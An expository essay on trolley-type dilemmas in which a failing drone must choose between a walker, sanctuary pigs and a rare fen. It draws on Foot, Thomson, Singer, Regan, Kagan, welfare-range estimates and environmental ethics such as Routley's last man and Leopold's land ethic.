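# Trolley-type dilemmas in which a drone must choose among humans, sentient animals and ecosystems

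## The dilemma and the terms needed to discuss it

A trolley-type dilemma is a thought experiment in which an agent cannot prevent harm and can only influence who or what suffers it. In the best-known version, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and the driver can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. A drone can face the same kind of choice if it is failing and could come down on a human being, a group of animals that can feel pain, or an ecosystem. This is a forced-choice dilemma because every option, including doing nothing, does serious harm.

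People agree that every human a drone might harm matters, but they disagree about whether pigs or a wetland matter too, and about how much each possible victim matters. Most of the vocabulary for these disagreements comes from animal ethics and environmental ethics, which took shape in the 1970s, slightly later than the trolley form of the dilemma.

### The trolley problem

The English philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, used the tram case to test the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not aim at, even where it would be wrong to aim at the same harm as an end or as a means. Foot's first example was the pilot of an aircraft about to crash, who must decide whether to steer from a more to a less inhabited area. She replaced the pilot with a tram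 driver, with five men on one track and one on the other, to match her contrasting case more closely. In that case, a judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

Both cases trade one life for five. Yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one, and most of us find the judge's option appalling. Defenders of double effect point out that the judge needs his victim to die and the driver does not. If the man on the track survived, the driver would have no reason to kill him. Foot had once thought the arguments for the doctrine conclusive, but she came to prefer the explanation that a negative duty not to injure people is generally stricter than a positive duty to aid them. The driver has a negative duty towards both the five and the one, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would injure one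 man to aid others, and Foot thought the driver's case could not justify that.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1976) gave the puzzle its name in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a passer-by standing next to the switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he lets the five die but kills nobody. Thomson thought he may still throw the switch. She also thought that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor whose organs would save five patients, although the surgeon too would be killing one person rather than letting five die. She then defined the trolley problem as the question of why the passer-by may act and the surgeon may not. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* recounts that she later decided she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution.

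In *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays he edited, Hallvard Lillehammer explains that the trolley problem in its strict sense requires a pair of cases that involve the same harms but that most people judge differently. It is therefore not the question of whom the tram should hit. He also records a looser use of the name, for any schematic story in which a few actors choose among a few actions with fixed outcomes. The drone dilemma is a trolley problem in roughly this looser sense, but even there it fits badly, because the outcomes of a drone's fall are not fixed.

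### The falling-drone case

A failing cargo drone will come down on a footpath unless it steers toward either a barn at an animal sanctuary or a rare fen (a peat-forming wetland fed by groundwater).

| Where the drone comes down | What is there | Chance of the loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footpath, if it does not steer | One walker with 40 years to live | 0.3 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 human life-years |
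| Sanctuary barn | 20 pigs with 10 years to live each | 0.9 for each pig | 20 × 0.9 × 10 = 180 pig life-years |
| Fen | A rare fen with no sentient animals present | 0.5 | A 0.5 chance of losing the fen for good |

The case is invented and does not come from a real accident or a published author. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

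The averages hide some differences. On the footpath the likeliest result, at 0.7, is that nobody dies. In the barn a good result is almost impossible, and on average 18 of the 20 pigs die. The fen is equally likely to suffer no loss or a total, permanent one. Foot noted that the certainty in her tram case was artificial, since in real life the man on the track might escape. *Ethical dilemma in conservation*, by Latombe, Arbieu and colleagues, contains the published case closest to the falling drone, and it restores the uncertainty by letting each track branch at random. It lists several rational ways of choosing under risk: take the option with the least bad worst result, the one with the best average, or the one with the best possible result. Expected loss is useful only to someone who chooses by averages. Someone who chooses by worst results will want to know that the drone can kill a person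 on the footpath but not in the fen, and may give little weight to the fact that the probability of that death is only 0.3.

Latombe and colleagues built a version of the trolley problem for conservationists. In their simplest example, a lake is drying out, and a large population of beavers will die unless somebody diverts a river, which would kill a smaller population living there. As in the original problem, the choice is between more deaths and fewer. They then vary the species, the kind of harm and the timing, but for simplicity they keep mostly to two options and draw individual animals on both tracks. They note that real decisions may offer more than two options and that conservation often affects people too.

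### Why the fen changes the problem

Twelve human life-years and 180 pig life-years are in different units, but both measure time that the walker or the pigs would lose by dying. Someone who wants a single scale can therefore propose a moral weight, a number *w* that converts a unit of an animal's welfare into units of human welfare. The expected loss in the barn is then 180*w* human life-years, and the question becomes how large *w* is.

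Nothing similar is available for the fen. It has no years of experience to lose, so it is not obvious what the 0.5 should multiply. The fen may also lack moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) reports the philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1974 argument that only things with interests can have moral standing, because anyone speaking on another's behalf has to represent that other's interests. A pig has an interest in not burning, but it is doubtful that a fen has an interest in anything. If it has none and Feinberg is right, nobody can wrong it.

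The fen could still have value. A thing has instrumental value when it serves something else, as a fen does when it filters drinking water or pleases botanists. It has intrinsic value when it is valuable in itself, whatever its uses. Everyone can agree that the fen has some instrumental value, but people dispute whether it also has intrinsic value. The fen in this case contains no sentient animals, so that the dispute is only about the fen itself. If frogs and water voles lived there, a person could object to its destruction solely for their sake.

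People also count harm to wholes differently from harm to individuals. Latombe and colleagues observe that people who value individuals will look at the absolute number harmed, while people who value species and populations will look at the share of the total. Twenty domestic pigs are a negligible share of all domestic pigs, but that doesn't reduce the harm to each of the twenty. The main reason to worry about the fen is that it is rare.

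### Who counts, and how much

An entity has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, not only for its value to others. Its moral status is how much, or how stringently, it counts compared with others that have standing. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* treats them as synonyms. Which entities matter and how much they matter are still distinct questions, and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes theories of moral status as answering both.

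Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. With that term in hand, the four main views on who has moral standing are short:

- Anthropocentrism is the view that only human beings have it.
- Sentientism is the view that all sentient beings have it, whatever their species.
- Biocentrism is the view that all living things have it, plants included.
- Ecocentrism is the view that species and ecosystems have it as well.

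In the falling-drone case, an anthropocentrist sees one possible victim, the human, and cares about the barn and the fen for the sake of the people who would miss them. A sentientist also counts the pigs, and a biocentrist adds the individual mosses and sedges in the fen, but only an ecocentrist counts the fen itself. Anthropocentrism, sentientism and biocentrism are normally forms of individualism, the view that only individuals have moral standing. Ecocentrism is a form of holism, the view that wholes such as the fen can also have moral standing.

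Deciding which things have standing does not rank the three losses. An ecocentrist can consistently put the walker first by giving the fen standing but a low status. People who make the same choice can also disagree about standing. The Stanford entry on environmental ethics distinguishes strong anthropocentrism, which gives intrinsic value to humans alone, from a weak form that gives non-human things some intrinsic value, but so much less that human interests nearly always win. Strong and weak anthropocentrists will nearly always send the drone to the same place, but they disagree about whether it wrongs the pigs.

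There can be a stronger reason to save one being than another even if both have equal moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status gives the example of Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer, who both hold, on different grounds, that death is much worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. That alone would justify saving the human first. In the falling-drone case, the walker stands to lose 40 years and each pig ten, so part of any preference for the walker may come from how much more the walker would lose.

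A constraint is a moral rule against doing a certain harm even when doing it would lead to a better outcome, such as the rule that stops Thomson's surgeon. Lexical priority is an ordering in which any amount of the first value outranks every amount of the second, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. If human life had lexical priority over animal life, the 0.3 risk to the walker would outweigh any number of animals in the barn, and on a strict reading, so would a one-in-a-million risk.

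Moral remainder is what an agent still owes or regrets after taking the best available option. The Stanford entry describes a similar "moral residue" that remains even when there was good reason to override the presumption against harming someone. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Knowing all the facts would not remove it, since someone could know every number in the table and still not know whether a fen can have a claim.

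### Outcome, act and design

People who argue about cases like this often confuse three questions: which outcome would be worst, what an agent may do, and what a designer should program in advance. They treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

Thomson gives an example of the gap between the first two. Suppose the surgeon's five patients need organs because he carelessly gave them the wrong drug. If he does not operate on the healthy visitor, the five will die and he will have killed them. Killing five is worse than killing one, but Thomson thinks he is still not permitted to operate. She concludes that ranking acts from better to worse does not settle which of them are permissible. A consequentialist, who thinks the right act is the one with the best outcome, will deny that there is a gap. But that is a substantive theory that needs an argument, and a table of expected losses does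 not provide one. Someone could think the walker's death would be the worst possible outcome and still object to steering into the barn, because the pigs were in no danger until the drone turned.

Design is different again, because a designer chooses one rule for many failures without knowing any of them in detail. Over a hundred failures with the numbers in the table, never steering would kill 30 walkers on average, always choosing the barn would kill 1,800 pigs, and always choosing the fen would destroy 50 fens. A country may not have 50 rare fens, so a choice that seems tolerable once can, as a rule, eliminate a habitat that was valuable because it was rare. The designer also has options that the falling drone lacks, such as adding a parachute or planning a route away from footpaths.

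*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, says that the trolley problem has become an engineering specification, though nobody meant it as one. The paper proposes a software component that learns from human feedback under one of two theories, either a utilitarian one that minimises casualties or a Kantian one that forbids using rational agents as mere instruments. The Kantian rule, as stated, does not protect a pig or a fen, and the utilitarian rule protects the pig only if someone counts its death as a casualty. *Toward animal-friendly robots* (2018) had already described machine ethics as a field concerned primarily with people. It presented a few Swiss prototypes, including a robot vacuum cleaner that is safe for ladybirds, as a first step towards extending the field beyond people.

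### Real settings with the same shape

Emergency landing is the closest case to this dilemma. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) uses an AI model as a safety assistant for a quadcopter that must land immediately in a city. The drone supplies photographs of several surfaces below it, and the model judges how suitable each one is. Whoever writes the criteria for a safe surface decides, perhaps without noticing, whether those criteria include harm to livestock or wetlands.

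Firefighting dilemmas have a different structure because the fire does the harm and the operator chooses whom to help. For example, an aircraft might have a single load of water while a fire moves towards a house, a stable and a bog. For *Trolley dilemma in the sky* (2021), Christen, Narvaez and colleagues built a simulator that put people in the position of operators of remotely piloted aircraft facing trolley-like dilemmas, including one firefighting mission. Foot described a similar choice, in which a doctor has one dose of a scarce drug that can save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Foot found this much easier than the judge's choice because the doctor weighs aid against aid and injures nobody.

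Pest control differs even more from the tram case. Latombe and colleagues report that killing invasive animals is an effective way to protect native species, and that critics call it unethical when the animals are sentient. If a drone drops poison, its operator intends to kill the animals, whereas the pigs in the barn would die as a side effect. The invasive animals are also the source of the danger, unlike anyone on Foot's tracks. To represent this, Latombe and colleagues put the invasive animal inside the trolley, where its weight on a scale sets the trolley in motion.

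## One human life against many animal lives

This section leaves out the fen for now and assumes the drone can only fall on the footpath or steer into the barn. To compare 12 human life-years with 180 pig life-years, someone has to decide how much a pig's interests count, how much a pig loses by dying, and whether the losses of 20 separate pigs add up to one large loss. Philosophers who agree that pigs matter disagree sharply about the last question.

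### Equal consideration of interests

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known answer to how much a pig's interests count. His principle of equal consideration of interests gives similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. If a burn hurts a pig as much as it would hurt the walker, their pain counts equally. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer recalls arguing in his book *Animal Liberation* that people commonly discount the interests of sentient animals merely because the animals are not human. He compared this bias, which he calls speciesism, to the biases behind racism and sexism.

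For Singer, equality is a rule about how to treat beings, and it does not require them to be alike. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes his point that equality among humans already works this way. We owe people's needs the same consideration even when they differ in intelligence or strength. Singer extends the rule to animals.

The principle allows a human's life to be worth more than a pig's, because the walker may have a much larger interest in staying alive. Someone who counts the walker's death as worse for that reason is no more partial than a doctor who treats a broken leg before a bruise. The principle only rules out giving the pig's interest less weight than an equally large human interest because of the pig's species.

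### What death takes away

On the deprivation account, death harms someone by depriving them of the good things they would have had if they had lived. The harm is measured by comparing the life that ended with the longer life they would otherwise have had, so even a painless death can be a great harm. The life-years in the falling-drone case are a crude version of this measure because they count how long each victim would have lived but not how good those years would have been. Ten life-years count the same for a contented pig, which loses a lot by dying, as for a pig in untreatable pain, which may lose nothing.

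On Jeff McMahan's account of time-relative interests, the strength of a being's interest in its future depends partly on how good that future would be, but the interest is discounted when the being's present mind is only weakly tied to its later mind through memory, intention and lasting character. The standard example is a newborn baby. The plain deprivation account implies that a newborn's death is worse than a 20-year-old's because the newborn loses more years. Many people find this hard to believe. McMahan can reply that the newborn has a weaker interest in those years, since very little in its mind connects it to the adult it would become.

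The same reasoning discounts the harm of death for a pig. Pigs remember and anticipate, but they probably do not plan several years ahead. Each pig in the barn still loses ten years, but on McMahan's account those years count for less than ten years of the same quality would for the walker. There is no agreed way to measure how much less.

### Regan's lifeboat

Singer is a utilitarian, so he adds up gains and losses across everyone affected. If there are enough pigs in the barn, their combined loss will exceed the walker's. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (2004, first published in 1983), the American philosopher Tom Regan argues that animals have strong rights but refuses to add up their losses in this way.

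Regan argues that many animals are subjects-of-a-life, meaning that they perceive, remember and want things, and that their lives go well or badly for them. He cautiously applies the term to mentally normal mammals aged one year or more, which clearly includes adult pigs, and allows that other animals may qualify. He holds that every subject-of-a-life has inherent value, the value of an individual as an end in itself. This value has no degrees and does not depend on the individual's happiness or usefulness. The walker and each pig therefore have equal inherent value and an equal right to respectful treatment, and nobody may treat any of them as a mere resource for others.

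His lifeboat case seems to put this equality under strain. Four normal adult humans and a dog are in a boat that can carry only four of them, and all will die unless one goes overboard. Regan thinks it should be the dog. Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, sets out the two principles Regan uses when someone innocent has to suffer harm:

- The miniride principle (from "minimise" and "override") applies when each individual would suffer a comparable harm. We should then override the rights of the few in preference to the rights of the many.
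- The worse-off principle applies when the few would suffer a greater harm than any one of the many would. We should then override the rights of the many.

The miniride and worse-off principles apply only if there are no special considerations. If a drone had to kill either one walker or five similar walkers, the miniride principle would favour sparing the five. If it had to either kill one walker or break the legs of a thousand, the worse-off principle would favour sparing the one.

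Regan applies the worse-off principle to the lifeboat because he thinks death would harm the dog less than it would harm the humans. Abbate explains in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations* that Regan measures the harm of death by the opportunities for satisfaction it closes off. He thinks, for example, that a woman in her prime loses more by dying than her senile mother would. Humans have more sources of satisfaction than dogs, and more varied ones. According to Abbate, Regan's 2004 preface adds a source that only rational beings have, the satisfaction of thinking impartially about moral choices.

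Regan (1985), replying to a review by Singer, accepted that it would not be wrong to throw a million dogs overboard to save the four humans, because he compares the harm to one individual with the harm to another, and a second dog does not increase what the first one loses. He also accepted that a million humans could be thrown overboard to save one dog if death would harm each of them less than it would harm the dog. On this view, if the drone had to kill either the walker or the pigs, it would not matter whether the barn held 20 pigs or 20,000.

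Edwards objects that Regan overlooks inherent value. When the dog drowns, a being with inherent value ceases to exist, and if all subjects-of-a-life have that value equally, this part of the loss is as great for the dog as for a human. Regan compares only the satisfactions they would miss. He had accused utilitarians of treating individuals as mere receptacles for good experiences, and Edwards thinks Regan ends up doing the same. Drawing lots would be the fair procedure among true equals. Regan rejected this because he thought no reasonable person would give the dog an equal chance. Edwards agrees that the dog should not get an equal chance, and concludes that Regan should give up the claim that inherent value is equal.

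Regan defends his position by distinguishing the value of an individual from the value of the life that individual leads. His 2004 preface uses this distinction against the philosopher R. G. Frey, who denied that all human lives are equally valuable. Regan agrees that the quality of a life can fall very low, but he denies that the person living it then has less inherent value. In the 1985 exchange he adds that nobody has a right to have their lesser harm count for more than someone else's greater harm. The dog has an equal right to have its harm weighed fairly, but its harm is outweighed.

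This is a reasonable answer for one dog and one human, since one of them can lose even when both are weighed fairly. It does not explain why a million dogs weigh no more than one. The same problem arises among humans, because under the worse-off principle one person who would lose 40 years of life could take priority over a million people who would each lose 20. Daniel Kary defends Regan in *Regan's Lifeboat Case and the Additive Assumption* (2020) by pointing out that critics assume the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Someone who rejects that assumption can deny that the dogs' lost experiences add up to more than the human's. *Rejecting an Additive Solution to Regan's Lifeboat Case* (2024) examines this defence and notes that it favours the human because the human's possible experiences have greater intrinsic value. That leaves unanswered Edwards's question of why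 equal inherent value plays no part in the choice.

Regan's focus on how much satisfaction each individual would lose by dying also creates problems. Edwards cites a version of the lifeboat by Judith Barad-Andrade in which the humans are cynical, friendless assembly-line workers who spend their free time watching television, while the dog has a loving family, has puppies at home and recently carried out a rescue. In this version, the humans do not obviously have more satisfaction to lose. Abbate raises the more troubling objection that Regan's measure would give the lives of oppressed people less value than the lives of the privileged, because oppressed people often have fewer opportunities for the satisfactions he ranks highest. She thinks he should stop comparing the value of lives altogether.

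### The argument from species overlap

Many people would find all this unnecessary, because the walker is human and the pigs are not. The argument from species overlap, also called the argument from marginal cases, is a challenge to that view. It starts from the fact that the mental capacities of some humans overlap with those of some animals:

1. If every human has a stronger claim than any pig, some morally relevant feature must explain the difference.
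2. Being human is not such a feature in itself.
3. The usual candidates, such as reason, language and the ability to plan a life, are missing in some humans, including infants and some people with severe cognitive impairments. Some pigs have these capacities to at least the same degree.
4. These humans have claims just as strong as everyone else's.
5. So a lack of these capacities cannot justify giving pigs a weaker claim.

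In an exchange of letters with Lynch, Singer makes the argument by asking why a dog does not have the right not to be a subject in painful experiments if a human infant at a similar or lower mental level has it.

The walker may well be an ordinary adult, in which case someone who accepts the argument can still save her because she has more to lose. The argument is a bigger problem for a designer who wants a rule that always puts humans first. A drone could follow such a rule by recognising a human shape. A rule based on mental capacities would be much harder to apply and might give less protection to a baby in a pram.

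The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the second premise. In his own summary on the University of Oregon's page for his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, he calls the comparison with racism and sexism a deep misconception that involves projecting human attitudes onto the universe. In his view, nothing matters to the universe, so a person can put humans first simply because they matter more to us. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, mentions his example of someone who hears that a human is trapped in a burning building, which is supposed to be a reason to help by itself.

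A racist could try to defend loyalty to his race in the same way. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against Julian Savulescu and Singer. It lists Savulescu's complaints, which include that Williams underestimates the similarity to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Williams does show that people can favour humans without making a mistake about the universe, but a racist need not make that mistake either, so this doesn't show that the preference is fair. His argument also doesn't establish how strong the preference should be. Someone could care more about humans and still think that removing a 0.3 risk to one human does not justify killing about 18 pigs.

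The American philosopher Shelly Kagan replies differently. He thinks the third premise leaves out the fact that the humans in question, unlike pigs, could have been persons, meaning beings with the developed psychological capacities of a normal adult. Someone whose brain was damaged at birth might have become a person without the injury, whereas no pig could have become one. Kagan uses the name "modal personism" for the view that this possibility raises moral status.

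McMahan argues in *On ‘Modal Personism’* that the view applies to few people, because it covers only humans who had the potential to become persons and lost it. It would cover even fewer on one plausible account of what makes us the same individual over time. If Kagan included beings that still have the potential, the view would have implausible implications for abortion and for some animals. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* expresses doubt that anyone can explain why a lost possibility should matter, beyond appealing to the intuition that it does.

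Even if these objections fail, modal personism does not give every human the same status. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, says it raises severely impaired humans above animals with similar minds but may leave them below ordinary adults. So he weakens the fourth premise too. He admits most people will find this hard to accept, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Whether equal welfare counts equally

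Kagan's larger disagreement with Singer is about moral status. Kagan calls it unitarianism to hold that people and animals have the same status, so that equal amounts of welfare count equally. In his own hierarchical view, animals have moral standing, but a pain of the same intensity and length matters less in a pig than in a person.

His main argument is that the features that give a being moral standing, such as psychological capacities, come in degrees. Unless there is some special explanation, we should expect beings with more of those features to count for more. Pigs have less developed capacities than people, so they should have a lower status. Animals also differ from each other, so some should have a higher status than others.

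The same argument implies that a cleverer person has a higher status than a less clever one. To avoid this, Kagan proposes only a few broad levels, perhaps half a dozen, with all normal adults sharing one. He argues that moral rules have to suit agents with limited knowledge, who could not reliably apply a scale with hundreds of steps. As an illustration, he places pigs with dogs and parrots, below persons and below animals such as great apes and dolphins, but above cows and rabbits. He insists that animals still count for far more than we ordinarily acknowledge and calls our treatment of them a moral horror.

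Kagan thinks hierarchy is close to common sense, and surveys can test that claim. *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021) argues that our intuitions support hierarchy less than one might suppose. Someone who thinks a pig's death matters less than a person's may believe only that the pig loses less by dying. To test for hierarchy, one has to imagine a pig and a person suffering exactly the same harm and ask whether the pig's harm still matters less.

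Kagan does not say how much less a unit of pig welfare should count, so his hierarchy alone cannot settle the choice between the path and the barn. He also discusses the idea that animals have weaker rights against harm than people do. Robert Nozick considered a related view, in which only people have such rights and animals count in a calculation of consequences. Both views matter more for whether the drone may steer than for how large the losses are.

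### The break-even point

If losses do add up, the comparison takes one line of arithmetic. With *w* as the moral weight of pig welfare, the expected losses in the barn and on the path are equal when

180*w* = 12, so *w* = 12/180 = 1/15, or about 0.067.

On the additive view, the drone should steer into the barn if *w* is below 1/15 and stay on course if *w* is above 1/15, because the barn is then the greater loss. A person can therefore value a year of a pig's life at only a tenth of a year of the walker's and still conclude that the drone should stay on course.

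The best-known published figures come from *Welfare Range Estimates* by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst that an individual can feel at a given time. The median estimate for pigs is 0.515 of the human range, with a 5th percentile of 0.005 and a 95th percentile of 1.031.

Nobody can measure the intensity of a pig's pleasure directly, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They started with theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or choose between options. They listed more than 90 traits that, on those theories, might go with more intense feelings, and searched the literature for evidence of each trait in 11 farmed species. They used several models to turn the results into scores and a simulation to combine the models. They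 also adjusted the scores for how fast each species may experience time and for the probability that it is sentient. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives a mean probability of sentience of 0.925 for pigs.

If we use these figures for *w*, the results are as follows.

| Value used for *w* | Expected loss in the barn, in human life-years | Additive verdict |
|---|---|---|
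| 0.005 (5th percentile) | 0.9 | Steer into the barn |
| 0.067 (break-even) | 12 | Tie |
| 0.515 (median) | 92.7 | Stay on course |
| 1.031 (95th percentile) | 185.6 | Stay on course |

Most, but not all, of the published range is above the break-even point. The 5th percentile is very low because the estimate includes a model based on neuron counts. Without that model, the 5th percentile would be about 0.20, still three times the break-even value. Rethink Priorities also gives a credence of 0.65 to the looser claim that humans and the vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of each other, assuming that the animals are sentient and that only pleasure and pain determine welfare. Even a weight of 0.1 would put the loss in the barn at 18.

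The median estimate of 0.515 would have to be cut by about 87 per cent to reverse the verdict. Rethink Priorities suggests that someone who thinks welfare includes more than pleasure and pain might cut the estimates by about two thirds. It also accepts that the estimates may be too high because few studies report that an animal lacks a trait, and it considers a further cut of 25 to 50 per cent reasonable for that. Cutting the median by two thirds and then by half reduces it to about 0.086, and the barn is still the greater loss, at 15 human life-years against 12.

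Rethink Priorities calls these figures placeholders, and they should not be taken as measurements. Its reviewers scored each trait as present or absent, although many traits come in degrees. Bob Fischer, who wrote up the estimates, agreed with the limitations described in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* when he replied to it in June 2026. He said correcting for them would push the numbers in different directions, and that he had never taken the precise values very seriously.

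A more basic objection is that a welfare range estimates how intensely a pig can feel, not how much those feelings count morally. The estimates translate directly into moral weights only if unitarianism is true. Rethink Priorities assumes that it is and considers the hierarchical alternative very hard to defend, but accepts that a hierarchist could reasonably discount animal welfare. On the median estimate of intensity, Kagan could endorse steering the drone into the barn only if he counted a unit of pig welfare at less than about 13 per cent of the same unit in a person. His argument does not rule out so steep a discount, but he does not argue for one.

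A welfare range is also a poor measure of what a pig loses by dying. A pig with a good life loses the good years ahead, so only the positive part of its range matters. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an imaginary chicken whose worst experiences are nine times as intense as its best. If pigs were like that, and human lives were never worse than neutral, a pig's range could be 0.515 of a human's while its best possible year was worth only about 0.05 of a human's best. The expected loss in the barn would then be about 9 human life-years, which would reverse the verdict. McMahan's discount for weak ties to the future would lower the figure further.

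The additive method also has an uncomfortable result. At the median weight, each pig in the barn has an expected loss of about 4.6 human life-years, so three pigs are enough to outweigh the 0.3 risk to the walker, and nine are enough to outweigh her certain death. Someone who finds this absurd can lower *w*, but for any weight above zero, some number of pigs will still outweigh her. Only refusing to add, as Regan does, removes that implication.

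### When the human faces only a risk

Regan's principles do not settle the falling-drone case either. In his lifeboat case, the dog runs the same risk of dying as each human, and everyone will drown if nobody acts. The walker has a 0.3 chance of dying if the drone stays on course, and the pigs are in no danger unless it turns. Abbate reports that Regan meant the worse-off principle for cases where the individual we harm would have been harmed anyway, which is not true of the pigs.

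Regan also says it is categorically wrong to force an animal to run a risk it would not otherwise run so that others might benefit. He was explaining why he would throw the dog overboard but would not allow laboratory experiments on dogs. Taken literally, this principle would forbid the drone to steer into the barn, however great the danger to the walker. Singer replies with an objection borrowed from the philosopher Dale Jamieson. We do not ask whether someone fell into the water or was pushed before we pull them into a lifeboat, so it seems odd that the dog's fate should depend on how it came to be on board. This is a good objection to giving so much weight to how a danger arose, but it is less clear that it applies to the pigs, who are not yet in danger when the drone has to choose.

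Even if the worse-off principle does apply, we still have to know whether to compare the harms that might happen or those harms discounted by their probability. If we compare possible harms, the walker could lose 40 years and each pig only ten, so the walker takes priority. But she would still take priority if her risk were one in a million, and the drone would then have to kill a barn full of pigs to spare her a danger smaller than many she accepts every day.

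The walker's expected loss is 12 human life-years, and each pig's is 9*w*. She still comes first, since 9*w* is less than 12 unless a year of a pig's life is worth more than a year of hers. But the result now depends on her risk. At the median weight of 0.515, a pig's expected loss equals hers when her chance of dying is about 0.12. Around that point the harms are comparable, so the miniride principle applies and the drone should spare the 20 pigs. A small error in estimating her risk could therefore determine whether the number of pigs matters.

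## Whether an ecosystem has value beyond the animals and people in it

The fen has no experiences to lose, so neither way of comparing the walker with the pigs works for it. If the drone destroys the fen, people will lose whatever they were getting from it. Philosophers disagree about whether anything else of value will be lost.

### What an ecosystem is

*Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems*, a page by the animal advocacy organisation Animal Ethics, defines an ecosystem as all the living things in an area together with the non-living things they interact with. In the falling-drone case, the living things are mosses, sedges and microbes, and the non-living things are peat and water.

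The definition sets no boundary for the area. A fen depends on groundwater that may have fallen as rain on hills several kilometres away. A hydrologist might include those hills, while a botanist might draw the boundary where the sedges end. Each boundary suits its purpose, but if ecosystems have moral standing, there should be some answer to how many the drone is putting at risk.

Fens also change when nobody touches them. As peat builds up, the surface can rise out of reach of the groundwater, and the fen becomes a rain-fed bog. Trees can also spread into a fen and turn it into wet woodland. We could describe either change as one ecosystem ageing or as one ecosystem replacing another, and it is hard to see what observation would show which is correct.

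Harming a fen is more than changing it, so we need a standard for when a fen is worse off. In *Two Views of Animals in Environmental Ethics*, Comstock argues that no single state of an ecosystem is its natural or healthy one. He says that a healthy Wake County, North Carolina, could contain anywhere from one to a million white-tailed deer, depending on everything else in the county.

Comstock gives a good reason to distrust precise claims about ecosystem health, but total destruction is easier to identify. An ecosystem can be destroyed even though it has no exact edge, just as a quarry can remove a hill. A fen, for example, no longer exists by any definition once the peat and all the sedges are gone.

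### The last man

In 1973 the Australian philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man alive, who destroys every living thing he can before he dies. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, reconstructs what the example was for. Routley was attacking a principle he thought central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish if they don't harm others and are unlikely to harm themselves irreparably. His argument is short:

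1. If the principle is right, the last man does nothing wrong.
2. The last man does something wrong.
3. So the principle is mistaken.

This shows at most that the principle leaves something out. An argument for intrinsic value needs two more steps:

4. The wrong cannot be a loss of usefulness to people, because nobody will be left to use anything.
5. The best explanation is that the things he destroys have intrinsic value.

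The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Routley with this further conclusion, but Lamb points out that the 1973 paper does not mention intrinsic value.

In Routley's story, the last man also kills animals, though we can suppose he does so painlessly. A sentientist can still object for the animals' sake, since they lose the rest of their lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on environmental ethics removes this complication by supposing that all the animals are already dead and that the last human fells the last tree of its species. In the equivalent case for the fen, the last person drains the last fen when no animals are left anywhere. Many people will still feel this is wrong, though perhaps less strongly than in the original case.

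The last man also seems to be destroying things for fun, so we may be reacting to his character. Routley's second example removes that motive. A large last generation, left sterile by radiation, humanely kills the wild animals and replaces the remaining forests with quarries and plantations, perhaps only to meet reasonable needs. Routley thought these people behave badly too. That is harder to accept, either because the last man's bad motives explained part of our first reaction or because reasonable needs outweigh whatever value the forests have.

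Someone may also not share the intuition. The philosopher Don Mannison, whom Lamb quotes, objected that a survey of how people respond would not show which response is right. In 1903 G. E. Moore judged it better for a beautiful world to exist than an ugly one, even if nobody could ever see either, but he later decided that nothing can be good unless somebody is having an experience.

Even Moore's earlier view would have given the fen little value, because he thought the value of unseen beauty was negligible compared with the value of someone's awareness of beauty. A person could therefore accept all five steps of the last-man argument and still give the fen too little value to justify a 0.3 risk to the walker. The argument also doesn't show that the fen matters as a whole, since the last person may do wrong only because each individual moss matters.

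### Leopold's land ethic

The American forester Aldo Leopold argued for valuing the ecosystem as a whole. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), he described land as a community of soils, waters, plants and animals. Food chains carry energy up from the soil through this community, and death and decay return it. He held that an act is right when it tends to preserve the community's "integrity, stability, and beauty" and wrong when it tends otherwise.

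The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Leopold offered no systematic theory to support this, so any list of premises is a reconstruction. One version is:

1. Members of a community have obligations to each other and to the community itself.
2. Ecology shows that humans belong to a community that includes soils, waters, plants and animals.
3. So humans have obligations to that community and its members.

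The argument seems to use "community" in two senses. An ecological community is a set of organisms that live in the same place and affect one another, often by eating one another. The communities that give us obligations usually involve cooperation or shared expectations, which people do not have with plants such as sedges. Ecological evidence that we depend on wetlands therefore does not establish that we owe them anything.

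J. Baird Callicott, an American philosopher who defends Leopold, replies that this objection mistakes what kind of theory Leopold's is. He reads Leopold as basing moral standing on feeling, so that the land matters because we can come to love and respect it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that many people feel no affection for the land. If moral standing depends on feeling, it is unclear why these people should protect a fen. The same problem would arise for pigs if someone felt nothing for them, but a sentientist could still cite the pigs' suffering as a reason to protect them.

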